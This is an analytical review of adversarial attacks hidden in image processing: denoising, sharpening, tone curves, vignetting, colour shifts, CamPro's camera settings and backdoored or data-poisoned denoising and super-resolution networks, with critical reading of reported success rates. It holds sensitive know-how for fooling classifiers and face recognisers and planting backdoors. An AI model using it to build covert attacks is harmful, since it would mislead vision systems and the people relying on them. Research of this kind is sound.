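Pasadena is counted as successful whenever the classifier's answer differs from its answer on the noisy picture, even if ordinary denoising alone would have changed the answer. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often ordinary denoising does this. One of their charts shows it with a success rate of zero, but that is probably a drawing convention, because a denoiser that removes this much noise is unlikely to leave every label unchanged.

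The lack of an error rate without an attack matters little for the white-box results, since ordinary denoising would not change nearly every answer. It matters more for transfer, where the rates are lower. SA, one of the weak attacks, fooled ResNet50 on 25.1%, 25.7% and 26.1% of the noisy pictures, depending on which Inception classifier it was computed on, but fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 on less than 4%. SA is therefore probably not causing most of ResNet50's errors. ResNet50 may misclassify about a quarter of the noisy pictures even without an attack, though this is an inference because the paper doesn't report that rate.

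If it is correct, the success rates for ResNet50 need adjusting. Suppose ResNet50 already misreads 25.1% of the pictures and all of these count as successes, although they don't measure either attack. Pasadena's 78.2% then includes 53.1% that the attack caused. Dividing this by the 74.9% that ResNet50 would have read correctly gives a success rate of about 71%. The same adjustment lowers TIDIM's rate from 54.6% to about 39%, so Pasadena still leads.

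Denoising also affects ResNet50 differently. When DIM ran on denoised instead of noisy pictures, its transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-ResNet-v2 fell from 49.2% to 36.7%, while its transfer to ResNet50 rose from 52.3% to 66.8%. Cheng and colleagues discuss only the fall. Perhaps ResNet50 misclassifies smoothed pictures more often than the Inception classifiers do, in which case some of its errors come from ordinary denoising. Ordinary denoising probably causes errors on less than a third of the pictures, since one of the attacks on denoised pictures fooled ResNet50 only 31.1% of the time. Running all four classifiers on denoised pictures with no attack would have shown how many errors denoising causes by itself.

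### What happens with more noise?

Cheng and colleagues also varied the strength of the Gaussian noise from 0.01 to 0.2. As the noise grew, white-box success against Inception-v4 stayed at 100%, but transfer to Inception-v3 fell from 84% to 58%. They suggest that random noise interferes with the attack. Ordinary errors should become more common with more noise, so the fall is evidence that they don't account for most of the transfer between these two classifiers.

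This is a problem for an attacker, because phones need denoising most in the dark, where the noise is strongest. At the weak end, noise of 0.01 is only about 2.5 brightness levels, which leaves very little grain to remove. The 84% therefore reflects the filtering of nearly clean pictures more than adversarial denoising. The paper gives no quality scores for this test.

Another experiment used Tiny-ImageNet-C, a collection of small pictures with several kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Besides shot noise, these include impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels very bright or very dark, and speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor. The table gives success rates, in percent, for the attack computed on the classifier ResNet-101. The transfer column shows how often the same attack also fooled another classifier, EfficientNet.

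| Noise | Severity | SSIM before | SSIM after | White-box success | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot | 1 | 0.828 | 0.844 | 82.3 | 25.6 |
| Shot | 3 | 0.639 | 0.714 | 62.0 | 24.0 |
| Shot | 5 | 0.462 | 0.540 | 47.6 | 23.7 |
| Impulse | 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 81.8 | 29.0 |
| Impulse | 3 | 0.593 | 0.660 | 59.9 | 28.1 |
| Impulse | 5 | 0.389 | 0.464 | 44.4 | 26.6 |
| Speckle | 1 | 0.869 | 0.865 | 80.3 | 20.9 |
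| Speckle | 3 | 0.534 | 0.631 | 57.6 | 24.4 |
| Speckle | 5 | 0.429 | 0.546 | 54.6 | 26.0 |

These results are the most direct evidence that a denoiser can attack a classifier while improving picture quality, because they include SSIM before and after denoising. Every picture set got cleaner except those with the mildest impulse and speckle noise. But the attack succeeded much less often than on the DEV pictures. Even with full access to the classifier, it failed on about half of the pictures with the strongest shot noise.

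The transfer rate from ResNet-101 to EfficientNet was only 20.9% to 29.0%, though Cheng and colleagues call rates of around 30% high for a transfer attack. It's hard to say how much of this the attack caused without the classifiers' error rates on normally denoised pictures. In the opposite direction, transfer under speckle noise rose from 21.5% at the mildest level to 39.0% at the strongest, while white-box success fell from 84.1% to 55.4%. An attack that gets weaker on its own target shouldn't get stronger on another, so the classifier's ordinary errors probably account for much of the rise.

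The table also doesn't show how well the same denoiser would have performed without the attack. If it had raised the SSIM from 0.639 to 0.75, for instance, the attack would have removed about a third of the gain. The size of this loss would matter to a camera maker comparing the two versions, since a large loss of quality could reveal the manipulated pipeline.

### A hardened classifier and simpler parts

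A common defence is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked pictures with their correct labels. Cheng and colleagues tested a ResNet50 that had been trained this way using FGSM. With full access to the classifier, Pasadena still fooled it on 98.5% of the pictures, compared with 90.6% for MIFGSM, the best rival attack. This training prepares a classifier for small changes to individual pixels, and Pasadena can make larger ones because it doesn't limit their size.

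The defence worked better against transferred attacks. Attacks computed on the three Inception classifiers fooled the hardened ResNet50 on 51.3% to 55.4% of the pictures, compared with 78.0% to 81.0% for the ordinary one. Rival attacks that add noise fooled the hardened classifier on about 29% to 41%. Again, some of these errors would probably have happened without an attack. Even C&W, which makes very small changes, fooled the hardened classifier on about 30% of the pictures.

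Cheng and colleagues also built a simple variant from a 5-by-5 Gaussian filter and the Canny edge detector. Its white-box attacks succeeded 99.9% to 100% of the time. They transferred between the Inception classifiers on 63.8% to 74.6% of the pictures, compared with 72.7% to 81.3% for the full version. So the neural denoiser and edge detector added 2 to 9 points, depending on the pair of classifiers.

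The choice of edges mattered more for image quality. With the neural denoiser, SSIM ranged from 0.3 to 0.4 across settings with Canny edges, and from 0.4 to 0.67 with neural edges.

### Which tests are missing?

Cheng and colleagues did not run the attack on a phone, so they did not test how long it would take, how much battery it would use or whether a user would notice a delay after pressing the shutter.

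They also didn't start from RAW images. In a camera, the noise enters before demosaicking and the tone curve. Demosaicking spreads the error of one cell to its neighbours, so averaging those neighbours cancels less of it, and the tone curve amplifies noise in dark areas. The Gaussian noise in the main tests is neither spread between neighbours nor amplified in dark areas. Researchers can imitate real noise more closely without a camera. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) converts a finished picture back into an approximate RAW image and adds Poisson and Gaussian noise there. The "attack" in its title is this simulated noise, used to train a program that brightens dark photographs. Researchers could test Pasadena on noise made the same way.

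The tests also left out what happens to a picture after denoising. Pasadena's output went straight to the classifiers, without the JPEG compression a phone would apply or any shrinking by a social network or messaging app. The tests therefore don't show whether the classifiers would still mislabel the picture after these steps.

Research on a related kind of perturbation suggests that further processing can be a serious obstacle. Some tools add faint perturbations to photographs to protect them from misuse by image-generating models. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) took 17 pictures protected by one such tool, UnGANable, from which a freely available image model had already removed the protection. The researchers then recomputed the perturbations, accounting for removal by that same model in each round of optimisation. Only 17%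 of the pictures, or about three of the 17, kept their protection. Nobody appears to have tested whether Pasadena's changes are harder to remove, but they could be, since they are larger and sit at the outlines of objects, where denoisers are designed to preserve detail.

Cheng and colleagues also did not test the pictures on human viewers. Their claim that people see nothing wrong rests on the quality scores and on example pictures they chose and judged themselves. A simple experiment would show people a normally denoised picture next to an adversarial one and ask which had been altered. It would be most informative at the setting used for the transfer tests.

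The tests covered only classifiers that name objects. Cheng and colleagues present their method partly as a way for people to protect themselves by sharing clean photographs that hostile face-recognition programs would misread. But they did not test it on a face recogniser, or on a detector that finds pedestrians in street scenes. Every attack was designed to cause any wrong label, so there is also no evidence on how often the method could produce a particular one, which would matter to someone who wants to be mistaken for a specific person.

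### Has anyone repeated or extended the work?

No independent group appears to have published a replication, so the numbers come from a single team, which chose the settings for its own method and all the competing ones. Cheng and colleagues suggested extending the attack to programs that remove blur, rain or haze, and eventually to a single program that repairs many kinds of damage.

The closest later work instead trains the attack into the denoiser. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) starts with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes a classifier mislabel many different pictures. The attacker trains a neural denoiser on ordinary pairs of noisy and clean pictures, and also on noisy pictures that contain a trigger, each paired with its clean version plus the pattern. The finished denoiser cleans ordinary pictures normally but adds the pattern when the input contains the trigger.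 Unmodified classifiers and object detectors then make errors on the output with high probability.

This supports the idea that a denoiser can both clean a picture and mislead the model that receives it. It doesn't confirm Pasadena's transfer rates or its explanation for them, because the harmful pattern here is an added perturbation, not a mixture of neighbouring pixels.

*BadSR* (2025) applies a similar backdoor to super-resolution, the step that enlarges a picture and fills in detail. It reports high success against three ordinary classifiers and against object detectors. Unlike the Pasadena tests, its experiments also measure the same classifiers' accuracy on pictures from a clean super-resolution model. On pictures without the trigger, the classifiers and detectors were about as accurate with the backdoored model as with the clean one, so super-resolution itself doesn't explain the errors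 on triggered pictures.

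## Can other automatic corrections hide an attack in the same way?

Other automatic corrections can also hide an attack, provided people expect them to improve the picture. An attacker can disguise changes as sharpening or the brightening of a night scene, just as with denoising. Researchers have also built attacks from darkened corners and haze, which look natural but make a picture worse, so there is no good reason for a camera to add them.

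The attacks differ in how much freedom the attacker has. One varies four settings of an imaginary lens, another varies 64 settings of a brightness curve, and several can give every pixel its own value.

### Sharper detail

Detail enhancement makes texture such as fur or brickwork stand out. Like unsharp masking, it strengthens whatever is left after subtracting a smoothed copy of the picture. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2019), in *EdgeFool*, let a small neural network do the smoothing and trained it anew for each picture to make this quantity as small as possible:

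10 · (smoothing error) + (score of the original label − best score of any other label)

The smoothing error measures how far the network's smooth copy is from that of an ordinary smoothing filter. Training stops once this error is below a fixed limit and the enhanced picture fools the classifier. The attack changes only lightness, measured from 0 to 100, and leaves the colours alone. A detail of d points comes out as

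100 · (1 / (1 + e^(−15d/100)) − 0.5)

so 2 points of detail become about 7.4. This amplification helps the attacker. If the network makes one pixel of the smooth copy a single point too dark, that point counts as detail, and the finished pixel ends up about three points too bright. The network can stay close to honest smoothing and still change the picture a lot.

EdgeFool fooled ResNet50 on more than 99% of the pictures, and 52% of the pictures made for ResNet50 also fooled AlexNet, a much weaker classifier from 2012. Shamsabadi and colleagues left a formal test with human viewers to future work.

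Ordinary detail enhancement also causes errors. In *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) applied it with the same settings, which changed ResNet50's prediction on 29% of the pictures. EdgeFool pictures made for ResNet18 fooled ResNet50 27.8% of the time, and those made for AlexNet 27.2%. So EdgeFool pictures made for these other networks were no more effective against ResNet50 than ordinary enhancement.

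### Imitating an honest filter

The 2020 paper also introduced a more general attack, FilterFool, in which a network directly produces the change to the picture. One part of the training objective keeps this change close to what a chosen ordinary filter would do. The other pushes the classifier towards a label from a different group of objects, so mistaking one dog breed for another isn't enough. The researchers tested FilterFool with two kinds of detail enhancement, gamma correction, and a logarithmic curve that brightens dark tones.

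The ordinary logarithmic curve changed ResNet50's classification of 6% of the pictures, and the adversarial version changed it for all of them. Both versions had an SSIM of 0.97 with the original. Shamsabadi and colleagues then showed 33 people pairs of ordinarily and adversarially filtered pictures for seven seconds each, and 83% of the responses reported no difference. This is the best evidence that an enhancement step can hide an attack. It would be stronger if the study had included some identical pairs, to show how often people report a difference that isn't there.

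FilterFool's network doesn't apply a true brightness curve, though, because it can change two equally bright pixels differently. The result is a true curve plus a small perturbation of each pixel, and it transfers to other networks the way such a perturbation does. Images made with the logarithmic filter to fool ResNet18 fooled ResNet50 in only 14.6% of attempts, about 9 percentage points more than the true logarithmic curve did.

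### Brightness

*ALA*, short for Adversarial Lightness Attack (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), limits the attacker to a curve that maps each lightness level to a new one. The curve changes a given level the same way everywhere in the picture, so it can't add a noise pattern. The tone curve in a camera's pipeline is the same kind of operation.

ALA divides the lightness scale into 64 pieces and adjusts the slope of each. With just four pieces and slopes of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, lightness values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would become 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, as they would under an ordinary brightening curve. ALA computes how the classifier's loss changes with each slope and improves the slopes over 100 rounds.

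At first Huang and colleagues required the curve to rise everywhere, so that brighter pixels stayed brighter. They then let it fall in places and started the search from random slopes. This fooled more classifiers but produced unnatural pictures, so they kept the new lightness values between the darkest and brightest values of the original image and added a penalty on nearly flat pieces of the curve, which stops similar tones from merging.

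The table gives success rates, in percent, for attacks computed on ResNet50. LPIPS uses the features of a neural network to measure how different two pictures look, and a score of 0 means no difference.

| Version of ALA | ResNet50 (white-box) | DenseNet121 | VGG19 | MobileNet-v2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curve | 84.3 | 11.6 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 0.072 |
| Rising curve, both limits | 74.0 | 6.9 | 13.5 | 14.2 | 0.039 |
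| Free curve, random start | 99.0 | 44.8 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 0.195 |
| Free curve, random start, both limits | 97.5 | 28.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 0.124 |

The last row shows the version Huang and colleagues recommend. When computed on each of the other three classifiers, it also fooled that classifier on 96% to 99% of the pictures, and it did as well against programs that recognise scenes.

But a camera's tone curve normally rises everywhere, and an engineer looking at this one would see that it makes some bright pixels darker than dim ones. Huang and colleagues argue that people accept odd light and shade because real scenes can have several lamps, which may be true of someone who sees only the picture. An attacker who needs a believable tone curve is limited to the first two rows, with 74% to 84% success and little transfer.

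The evidence that ALA's pictures look natural is also thin. ALA scored about 28.6 on NIQE, an automatic rating where lower is supposed to mean more natural. A noise attack that barely altered the picture scored 47.5, while a stronger one, whose noise Huang and colleagues could see on close inspection, scored 30.4. Since the attack with visible noise got the better score of those two, ALA's low score can't show that its pictures look natural, and there was no test with viewers.

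The same team also tried ALA in a room. They computed an attack with 16 pieces for photographs of 50 objects, rearranged the lamps to imitate the result and took each photograph again. The new photographs fooled the classifier 80% of the time. They don't report how often an arbitrary rearrangement of the lamps would have fooled it.

### Darkened corners

Many lenses let less light reach the corners of a picture than its centre. This is vignetting, and Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AVA*, used it as an attack. Their method multiplies each pixel by a brightness factor that combines three effects:

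V = A · G · T, where A = 1 / (1 + (R/f)²)² and G = 1 − αR

R is the pixel's distance from the centre, f is the focal length, and α sets how strongly the lens blocks slanting light. T describes a tilted camera and depends on two angles. At a distance of half the focal length, A alone leaves 64% of the brightness.

In the first version, the attacker adjusts only the focal length, α and the two angles, each within fixed bounds. With full access to each of the four classifiers, this attack fooled them 9% to 21% of the time on the DEV pictures. The second version lets G take a separate value for every pixel, about 50,000 values in a 224-by-224-pixel picture. A penalty keeps G close to the lens formula inside a closed curve around the centre. Outside the curve, where people expect darkness, the attack can choose G freely. The optimisation also moves the curve. This version fooled the classifiers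 97% to 99% of the time.

Tian and colleagues write that pictures made for ResNet50 fooled the other classifiers on 37% to 41% of attempts, but their results table shows 20% to 24%. A recolouring attack from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) transferred better on these pictures, at 28% to 34% in the same table. It steers a neural network trained to colour in greyscale photographs.

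They also claim better image quality than the noise-adding attacks. The BRISQUE scores support this on the smaller pictures of Tiny ImageNet. But on DEV, with ResNet50 as the target, the per-pixel version had the worst BRISQUE score of the seven attacks compared (21.3, against 17.5 for C&W).

Vignetting has a bigger problem as a disguise inside a camera, because the pipeline normally brightens the edges of the frame to remove it. Huang and colleagues also object that vignetting lowers image quality and may look suspicious. An attacker could instead alter the vignetting correction. Like vignetting, the correction multiplies each pixel by a brightness factor, so it could brighten the corners overall while hiding small deviations from the proper factors. This would disguise the attack as a denoiser does, since the output would look better than the input. Tian and colleagues tested only added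 darkening.

Correcting the attacked images with an automatic brightening program called Zero-DCE undid only a little of the damage. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack cut ResNet50's accuracy from 66% to 20%, and Zero-DCE raised it only to 29%.

Tian and colleagues list published attacks that use haze, rain and exposure, among others. Haze and rain have the same weakness as vignetting, because they occur in nature but a photo program should remove them. Exposure is different, because phones routinely brighten underexposed pictures. The listed exposure attacks target programs that diagnose eye disease from retinal photographs and programs that find an object that appears in several pictures.

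### Colour

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) describes an attack that changes a picture's colours. It divides the picture into regions, leaves people unchanged, keeps plants, sky and water within natural colours, and allows any colour for everything else. Using only the classifier's predictions, it tries random colour shifts, small ones first, until the prediction changes. It succeeded on 92% to more than 99% of ImageNet pictures. Pictures made for ResNet50 fooled AlexNet 59% of the time, but those made for AlexNet fooled ResNet50 only 11% of the time.

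ColorFool's altered pictures scored 5.24 on an automatic rating of visual appeal, and the originals scored 5.23. Still, a wall that changes from white to green is hard to pass off as a correction, because white balance adjusts the whole picture at once and a user who remembers the wall would notice. ColorFool is also weak evidence about attacks on face recognisers, since it doesn't alter people.

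### Few settings or many?

An attack is generally stronger when it can adjust more settings. In the vignetting tests on DEV, giving the attack one setting per pixel instead of four in total raised white-box success about fivefold or more, and transfer success from 3%–7% to 16%–29%. On Tiny ImageNet, the same change raised white-box success only about threefold, and transfer success from 6%–9% to 20%–38%. With four lens settings, an attack can do little except darken the picture smoothly, and most classifiers are robust to that.

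But the number of settings only partly explains an attack's success, because a few settings are enough if each can change the picture strongly. All four versions of ALA in the table have 64 settings, yet their success rates range from 74% to 99% depending on the limits. The recommended version also transferred from ResNet50 about as well as FilterFool, which can change every pixel separately.

The freedom to change each pixel separately becomes a drawback when the picture is processed again. In their 2020 paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues compressed attacked ImageNet pictures as JPEGs and gave them back to ResNet50. The table shows the success rates of some of the attacks, in percent. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture by two random amounts. BIM is a standard attack that adds noise in many small steps.

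| Attack | What it can vary | Uncompressed | JPEG, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Two colour shifts per picture | 89.0 | 66.7 |
| ColorFool | Two colour shifts per region | 91.7 | 60.6 |
| EdgeFool | Smoothing at every pixel | 98.1 | 51.9 |
| FilterFool, nonlinear detail | Every pixel | 100.0 | 62.1 |
| FilterFool, logarithmic | Every pixel | 100.0 | 36.3 |
| BIM | Every pixel | 100.0 | 50.4 |

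JPEG removes fine patterns, which a uniform colour shift like SemanticAdv's doesn't have. SemanticAdv is the weakest attack in the table before compression and the strongest after it, though its colours often look wrong. The logarithmic version of FilterFool, which is so hard to tell apart from an ordinary filter, loses almost two thirds of its success. FilterFool's detail version holds up better than expected for an attack that can change each pixel separately, perhaps because ordinary detail enhancement already causes many errors. The results don't include unattacked pictures after compression, so some of the remaining errors may come from JPEG itself.

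An attack with few settings also can't adapt as closely to one particular classifier. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) tested an extreme case, a single 3-by-3 filter per colour channel that stays the same for every picture. The attack has 27 weights and adds the filtered picture to the original, much as sharpening does. The abstract gives success rates of 30% to 80%. When filters trained on one classifier were used against another, their success rate was 69% to 102% of that of a filter trained on the second classifier.

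At that setting the PSNR is only 20 decibels, so a typical pixel is off by about 25 levels out of 255, and Warnecke and Rieck say the changes become visible. Some of the transfer must come from plain damage to the image, since an untrained edge filter fooled VGG-13 less often than random noise of equal strength did, and ResNet50 about equally often. Training on only 100 pictures raised success on VGG-13 from 27% to 56%. The exact rates are uncertain because the preprint is unfinished, with placeholders where two results should be, and its introduction gives a higher range of 45% to 94%.

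### How have the older results held up?

The white-box results held up well when Huang and colleagues reran the older attacks on four classifiers, three of which the original papers hadn't used. EdgeFool succeeded on 98.5% to 99.4% of the pictures, FilterFool on all of them, and ColorFool on 84% to 92%.

EdgeFool fooled unseen classifiers on 20% to 34% of the pictures, less than the 52% it had reached on AlexNet. ColorFool fooled them on 14% to 42% and FilterFool on 23% to 44%. ACE, an attack that adjusts colour curves, did best, at 37% to 62%, but it also changed the pictures most, with an LPIPS of about 0.3, compared with about 0.13 for EdgeFool.

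The claims about appearance have held up less well. Huang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, criticise a ColorFool picture for the unnatural mixed colours of a bird and the water around it, and EdgeFool's pictures for odd outlines around animals. They also say FilterFool's pictures look obviously processed, but this matters less for an attack disguised as enhancement, because pictures enhanced without an attack look processed too.

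## Can the attack be built into the device once instead of computed for every picture?

Researchers have built the attack into the device in two ways, neither of which requires optimisation for each picture. One permanently changes a camera's colour settings so that face recognisers fail on every picture it takes. The other trains a backdoor into a network that denoises or enlarges pictures. Unlike a per-picture attack such as Pasadena, the first makes the colours visibly wrong, and the second works only if someone gets a trigger into the picture.

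### Forty-one numbers in a camera module

*CamPro* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reconfigures an ordinary camera module, which combines a sensor with its ISP, so that software can find people in the pictures but not tell who they are. The aim is to protect privacy even from an app with permission to use the camera, or from malware that has taken over the phone's operating system. Both get only what the module puts out, so they can't steal a recognisable face if the module never produces one.

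Zhu and colleagues first tried a crude colour change that replaces each value x between 0 and 1 with 1 − x, as in a photographic negative. On 1,000 photographs of people, the face recogniser FaceNet matched only 1.6% of the negative faces to their originals, while a person detector missed about 30% of the people it had found in the originals. Face recognition seems to depend more on natural colour and shading than person detection does. But anyone can turn a negative back into a photograph, so the researchers looked for settings that are harder to undo.

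They used two steps that most ISPs have. The first is the colour matrix, which converts the sensor's own colours to standard ones. Each new colour is a mixture of the three old ones:

new red = clip(a₁₁ · red + a₁₂ · green + a₁₃ · blue)

The formulas for green and blue have the same form, so the matrix has nine numbers. "Clip" means that results below 0 become 0 and those above 1 become 1. The second step is the gamma curve, which many ISPs store as a table. CamPro chooses the height of the curve at 32 evenly spaced brightness levels, and the hardware connects these points with straight lines. The matrix and the curve together have 41 numbers, which are the same for every pixel of every picture.

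Each height can be anything from 0 to 1, so the curve may fall as well as rise. If it maps brightnesses of 0.3 and 0.7 both to 0.6, a dark pixel and a bright one come out the same. Clipping loses information in a similar way, so nobody can undo the processing simply by reversing the settings.

### Training against a recogniser that adapts

Zhu and colleagues tried the obvious method, which is to adjust the 41 numbers until one face recogniser fails. That recogniser's accuracy fell to 1.5%, but nine others still identified 16.4% of the faces on average, and the best of them identified 40.4%.

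CamPro therefore lets the recogniser adapt during training, which alternates between two steps. Let p be the probability that the recogniser gives to the right person. In one step, the recogniser trains on the altered pictures to make −log p small, which means getting better at them. In the other, the camera settings change to make this quantity small:

−log(1 − p) + 0.2 · (detection loss)

The detection loss grows when a person detector misses people or puts its boxes in the wrong place. Without this term, the best settings would turn every pixel the same colour, which hides the faces and everything else. The first term is 4.6 when p is 0.99 and 0.01 when p is 0.01, so the settings change mainly to defeat the recogniser at first, then mainly to help the detector once the recogniser is failing.

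This is a minimax problem, because the settings are chosen to minimise the best result the recogniser can achieve. Solving it exactly would mean fully retraining the recogniser after each small change to the settings, so Zhu and colleagues approximate the solution by alternating short bursts of training. They train the person detector along with the settings, so it adapts to the odd colours.

Public photographs have already passed through an unknown ISP, so the training can't apply the settings to RAW images. Instead, it undoes a typical gamma curve by raising each value to the power of 2.2, then applies the new matrix and curve.

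### How well do the fixed settings work?

In the main test, ten face recognisers had to match a photograph of one of 10,126 celebrities to another photograph of the same person. Their average accuracy was 84.3% on ordinary pictures and 0.3% on CamPro's, where none exceeded 1.5%. One of the ten had been used in the training, but its accuracy was 0.4%, about the same as that of the other nine. On a second collection, with different people, the average fell from 97.3% to 0.6%.

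Person detection declines much less. Average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its finds are correct, fell from 0.578 to 0.475. The detector found 65% of the people instead of 74%. Its average precision was only 0.284 with a low-resolution camera and 0.395 with a defocused one, both set to hide faces about equally well. When Zhu and colleagues gave the detector more weight in training, its average precision rose to 0.540, but face identification also rose, to 11.8%.

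They had adapted the detector to CamPro's colours, though, and they don't report how an ordinary detector performs on the same pictures. A secretly reconfigured camera would send its pictures to an ordinary detector, and the test with negatives suggests that this detector would miss more people.

The settings also worked on a real camera module. Zhu and colleagues used it to film photographs of faces on a monitor rather than live volunteers. Average identification accuracy fell from 95.9% with the normal settings to 0.13% with CamPro's. The effect survived real sensor noise and JPEG compression, which Pasadena's tests left out. But a monitor shows flat faces in steady light, so the test is weak evidence of how well the settings would work outdoors.

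Many ISPs blend several colour matrices, depending on whether they detect daylight or lamplight, so Zhu and colleagues had to multiply each one by their own matrix. If they had changed only one, the attack would have worked only under some lighting.

On phones, the researchers couldn't change the firmware without the manufacturer's access, so they set the same two steps through Android's camera interface. This worked on all eight phones they tried, which ran Android 8 to 13.

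### Recognisers that know about CamPro

The 0.3% applies to recognisers that have never trained on finished CamPro pictures. Zhu and colleagues also considered an opponent who knows the exact settings and can turn any number of face photographs into CamPro pictures for training. They retrained each of the ten recognisers in four ways. The highest of the 40 results was 19.5%, and the averages for the four ways ranged from 5.7% to 11.2%.

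These averages probably understate the accuracy a determined opponent could reach. Eight of the 40 retrained recognisers scored 0.0%, which looks more like failed training than perfect protection. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy fluctuated during training and that many of the networks memorised their training pictures. An opponent who tuned the training for longer might beat 19.5%.

A simpler countermeasure is to buy the same camera and photograph the people in the database again with it, so that both pictures have the same strange colours. This raised accuracy only from 0.3% to 0.6%. Zhu and colleagues also sent 300 CamPro pictures to Face++'s commercial face search, which recognised nobody. They suspect that it often failed to find a face.

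### Could fixed settings hide an attack?

CamPro shows that someone who changes a few numbers in an ISP once can make a whole class of recognition models fail, including models they have never tested, without extra computation for each picture. It doesn't show that the change would go unnoticed, since the pictures have an SSIM of only 0.44 with the originals and a typical pixel is off by about 76 levels out of 255.

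Zhu and colleagues considered limiting how much the settings could change, so that the pictures would look more normal. They found that slight changes didn't protect faces well enough, though they give no figures. This may be the paper's most important result for anyone trying to hide an attack. It is also consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that their brightness curve transferred poorly when it had to rise everywhere, even though they computed a new curve for each picture, which allows more freedom than using a single curve for all pictures.

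Visible colours matter less in surveillance video, because people review very little of it. For the pictures people do look at, CamPro adds an image enhancer, a neural network that runs on a separate computer. It trains on pairs of original and CamPro pictures, learning to restore the original everywhere except the faces, which it learns to make plain black. The enhancer raises the SSIM to 0.75 in simulation and to 0.62 on pictures from the real module. Face identification stays low, at 0.6% in simulation.

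A hidden attack would have to keep the faces looking normal too. Zhu and colleagues unintentionally came close to this when they tested whether an opponent could undo CamPro. They trained the same kind of network, but without training it to black out faces. The restored faces looked similar to the originals but lacked detail, and the ten recognisers identified only 5.3% of them on average. So a manipulated pipeline might combine fixed colour settings with a restoration network and produce pictures that pass for those of a mediocre camera. That is speculative, since Zhu and colleagues didn't score the quality of these faces or show them to viewers. The restoration network would also add computation to every picture.

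### The same methods as protection

Cheng and colleagues also propose Pasadena as a way to protect photographs that people want to share from face recognisers. The person altering the processing owns the phone, so access is not a problem. Appearance matters more in these photographs than in CamPro's images, and Pasadena is the better idea in this respect. Zhu and colleagues call CamPro unsuitable for selfies.

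But protection has to meet a higher standard than attack. Pasadena fooled unseen object classifiers about 75% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker. If each protected photograph had the same chance of fooling a face recogniser, independently of the others, and someone posted ten, the recogniser would have a 94% chance of identifying that person in at least one of them.

A photograph also can't change once it is posted, while the operator of a recogniser can collect protected pictures and train on them. Pasadena optimises against a fixed classifier. When Zhu and colleagues tried that approach with colour settings, up to 40.4% of faces remained identifiable. Software that protects a picture after it leaves the camera module does nothing against an app that reads the module directly. Zhu and colleagues make this objection to earlier protective tools, and it would apply to Pasadena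 unless Pasadena ran inside the module.

### A denoiser with a backdoor

The second way to build in an attack is to train it into a neural network. *I2I Backdoor* (short for "image-to-image") does this with five published network designs. The attacker trains a denoiser that adds a harmful pattern only to pictures that contain a trigger, then offers the denoiser for download.

The trigger is a faint pattern too, and the same one works on any picture. The attacker starts with random values and adds them to ten sample pictures, one after another. After each pass through the network, the attacker adjusts the values slightly to move the output towards the desired result. No value may exceed 15 levels out of 255. Computing the trigger took between 18 and 128 seconds on one graphics card, depending on the network.

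An optimised trigger moves the network's output closer to what the attacker wants even before the backdoor training begins. The training then changes the network less, so ordinary denoising suffers less. In one experiment, the backdoored network had to turn every triggered picture into an unrelated picture of a bug. The SSIM of one network design on normal pictures fell from 0.91 to 0.72 when the trigger was random noise, but stayed at about 0.91 with the optimised trigger.

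Training has two goals, denoising images normally and planting the backdoor, and improving one can harm the other. When they conflict, the method removes the part of the backdoor's update that would worsen normal denoising.

The backdoor is hard to remove by further training. The researchers trained the finished networks for another 50 rounds on clean pictures, using a tenth as many pictures as in the original training set. Triggered pictures still came out as the bug, with an SSIM of at least 0.998. A camera maker who downloads such a network and adapts it to its own sensor might therefore keep the backdoor without knowing it.

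### Poisoning the training data

*BadSR* assumes an attacker with less access, who publishes a dataset and never touches the network. A developer downloads the data and trains a super-resolution network on it, unaware of the tampering. The data consists of pairs, each with a small picture and the large original it came from. In 10% of the pairs, the attacker adds the trigger to the small picture and alters the large one, so that the network learns the wrong output for inputs that contain the trigger.

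The simplest wrong answer is a completely different picture, but a developer who looked through the data would notice pairs that don't match. BadSR hides the target instead. If y is the original large picture and y* is the picture the attacker has in mind, the poisoned version yₚ is the solution to this problem:

make ‖f(yₚ) − f(y*)‖² as small as possible, while ‖yₚ − y‖ ≤ ε

Here f stands for the features that a super-resolution network computes from a picture, and ε limits the visible change. The poisoned picture yₚ should look like the original to a person but resemble the target to the network. The poisoned pictures had an SSIM of 0.69 with the originals, compared with 0.10 for the method of *I2I Backdoor*. The paper's description of them as "almost identical" overstates a score of 0.69, but the developer has no originals to compare them with.

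To make the trigger, the attacker runs another optimisation, which changes the small picture so that a substitute super-resolution network enlarges it as badly as possible, with penalties for large or visible changes. A search procedure then picks the pairs that should influence the training most. The attack counts as successful if a separate classifier finds traces of the target in the enlarged picture. When the attacker poisoned only 5% of the pairs, this selection raised the success rate on one network from 50% to 68%. At 10%, it raised the rate from 80% to 86%.

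### What happens to the downstream models?

Both studies passed the processed pictures to classifiers and object detectors that the attacker hadn't changed. The table gives the ranges across five backdoored networks, three classifiers and three detectors. The middle column compares the backdoored network with a clean one on pictures without the trigger, using accuracy for classifiers and mean average precision for detectors.

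| Attack and downstream models | Change on ordinary pictures (points) | Success rate on triggered pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *I2I Backdoor*, classifiers | −1.4 to +0.3 | 72.5 to 85.9 |
| *I2I Backdoor*, detectors | −3.8 to +2.6 | 68.0 to 87.2 |
| *BadSR*, classifiers | −4.3 to −1.4 | 66.9 to 78.6 |
| *BadSR*, detectors | −2.1 to −1.4 | 62.4 to 70.2 |

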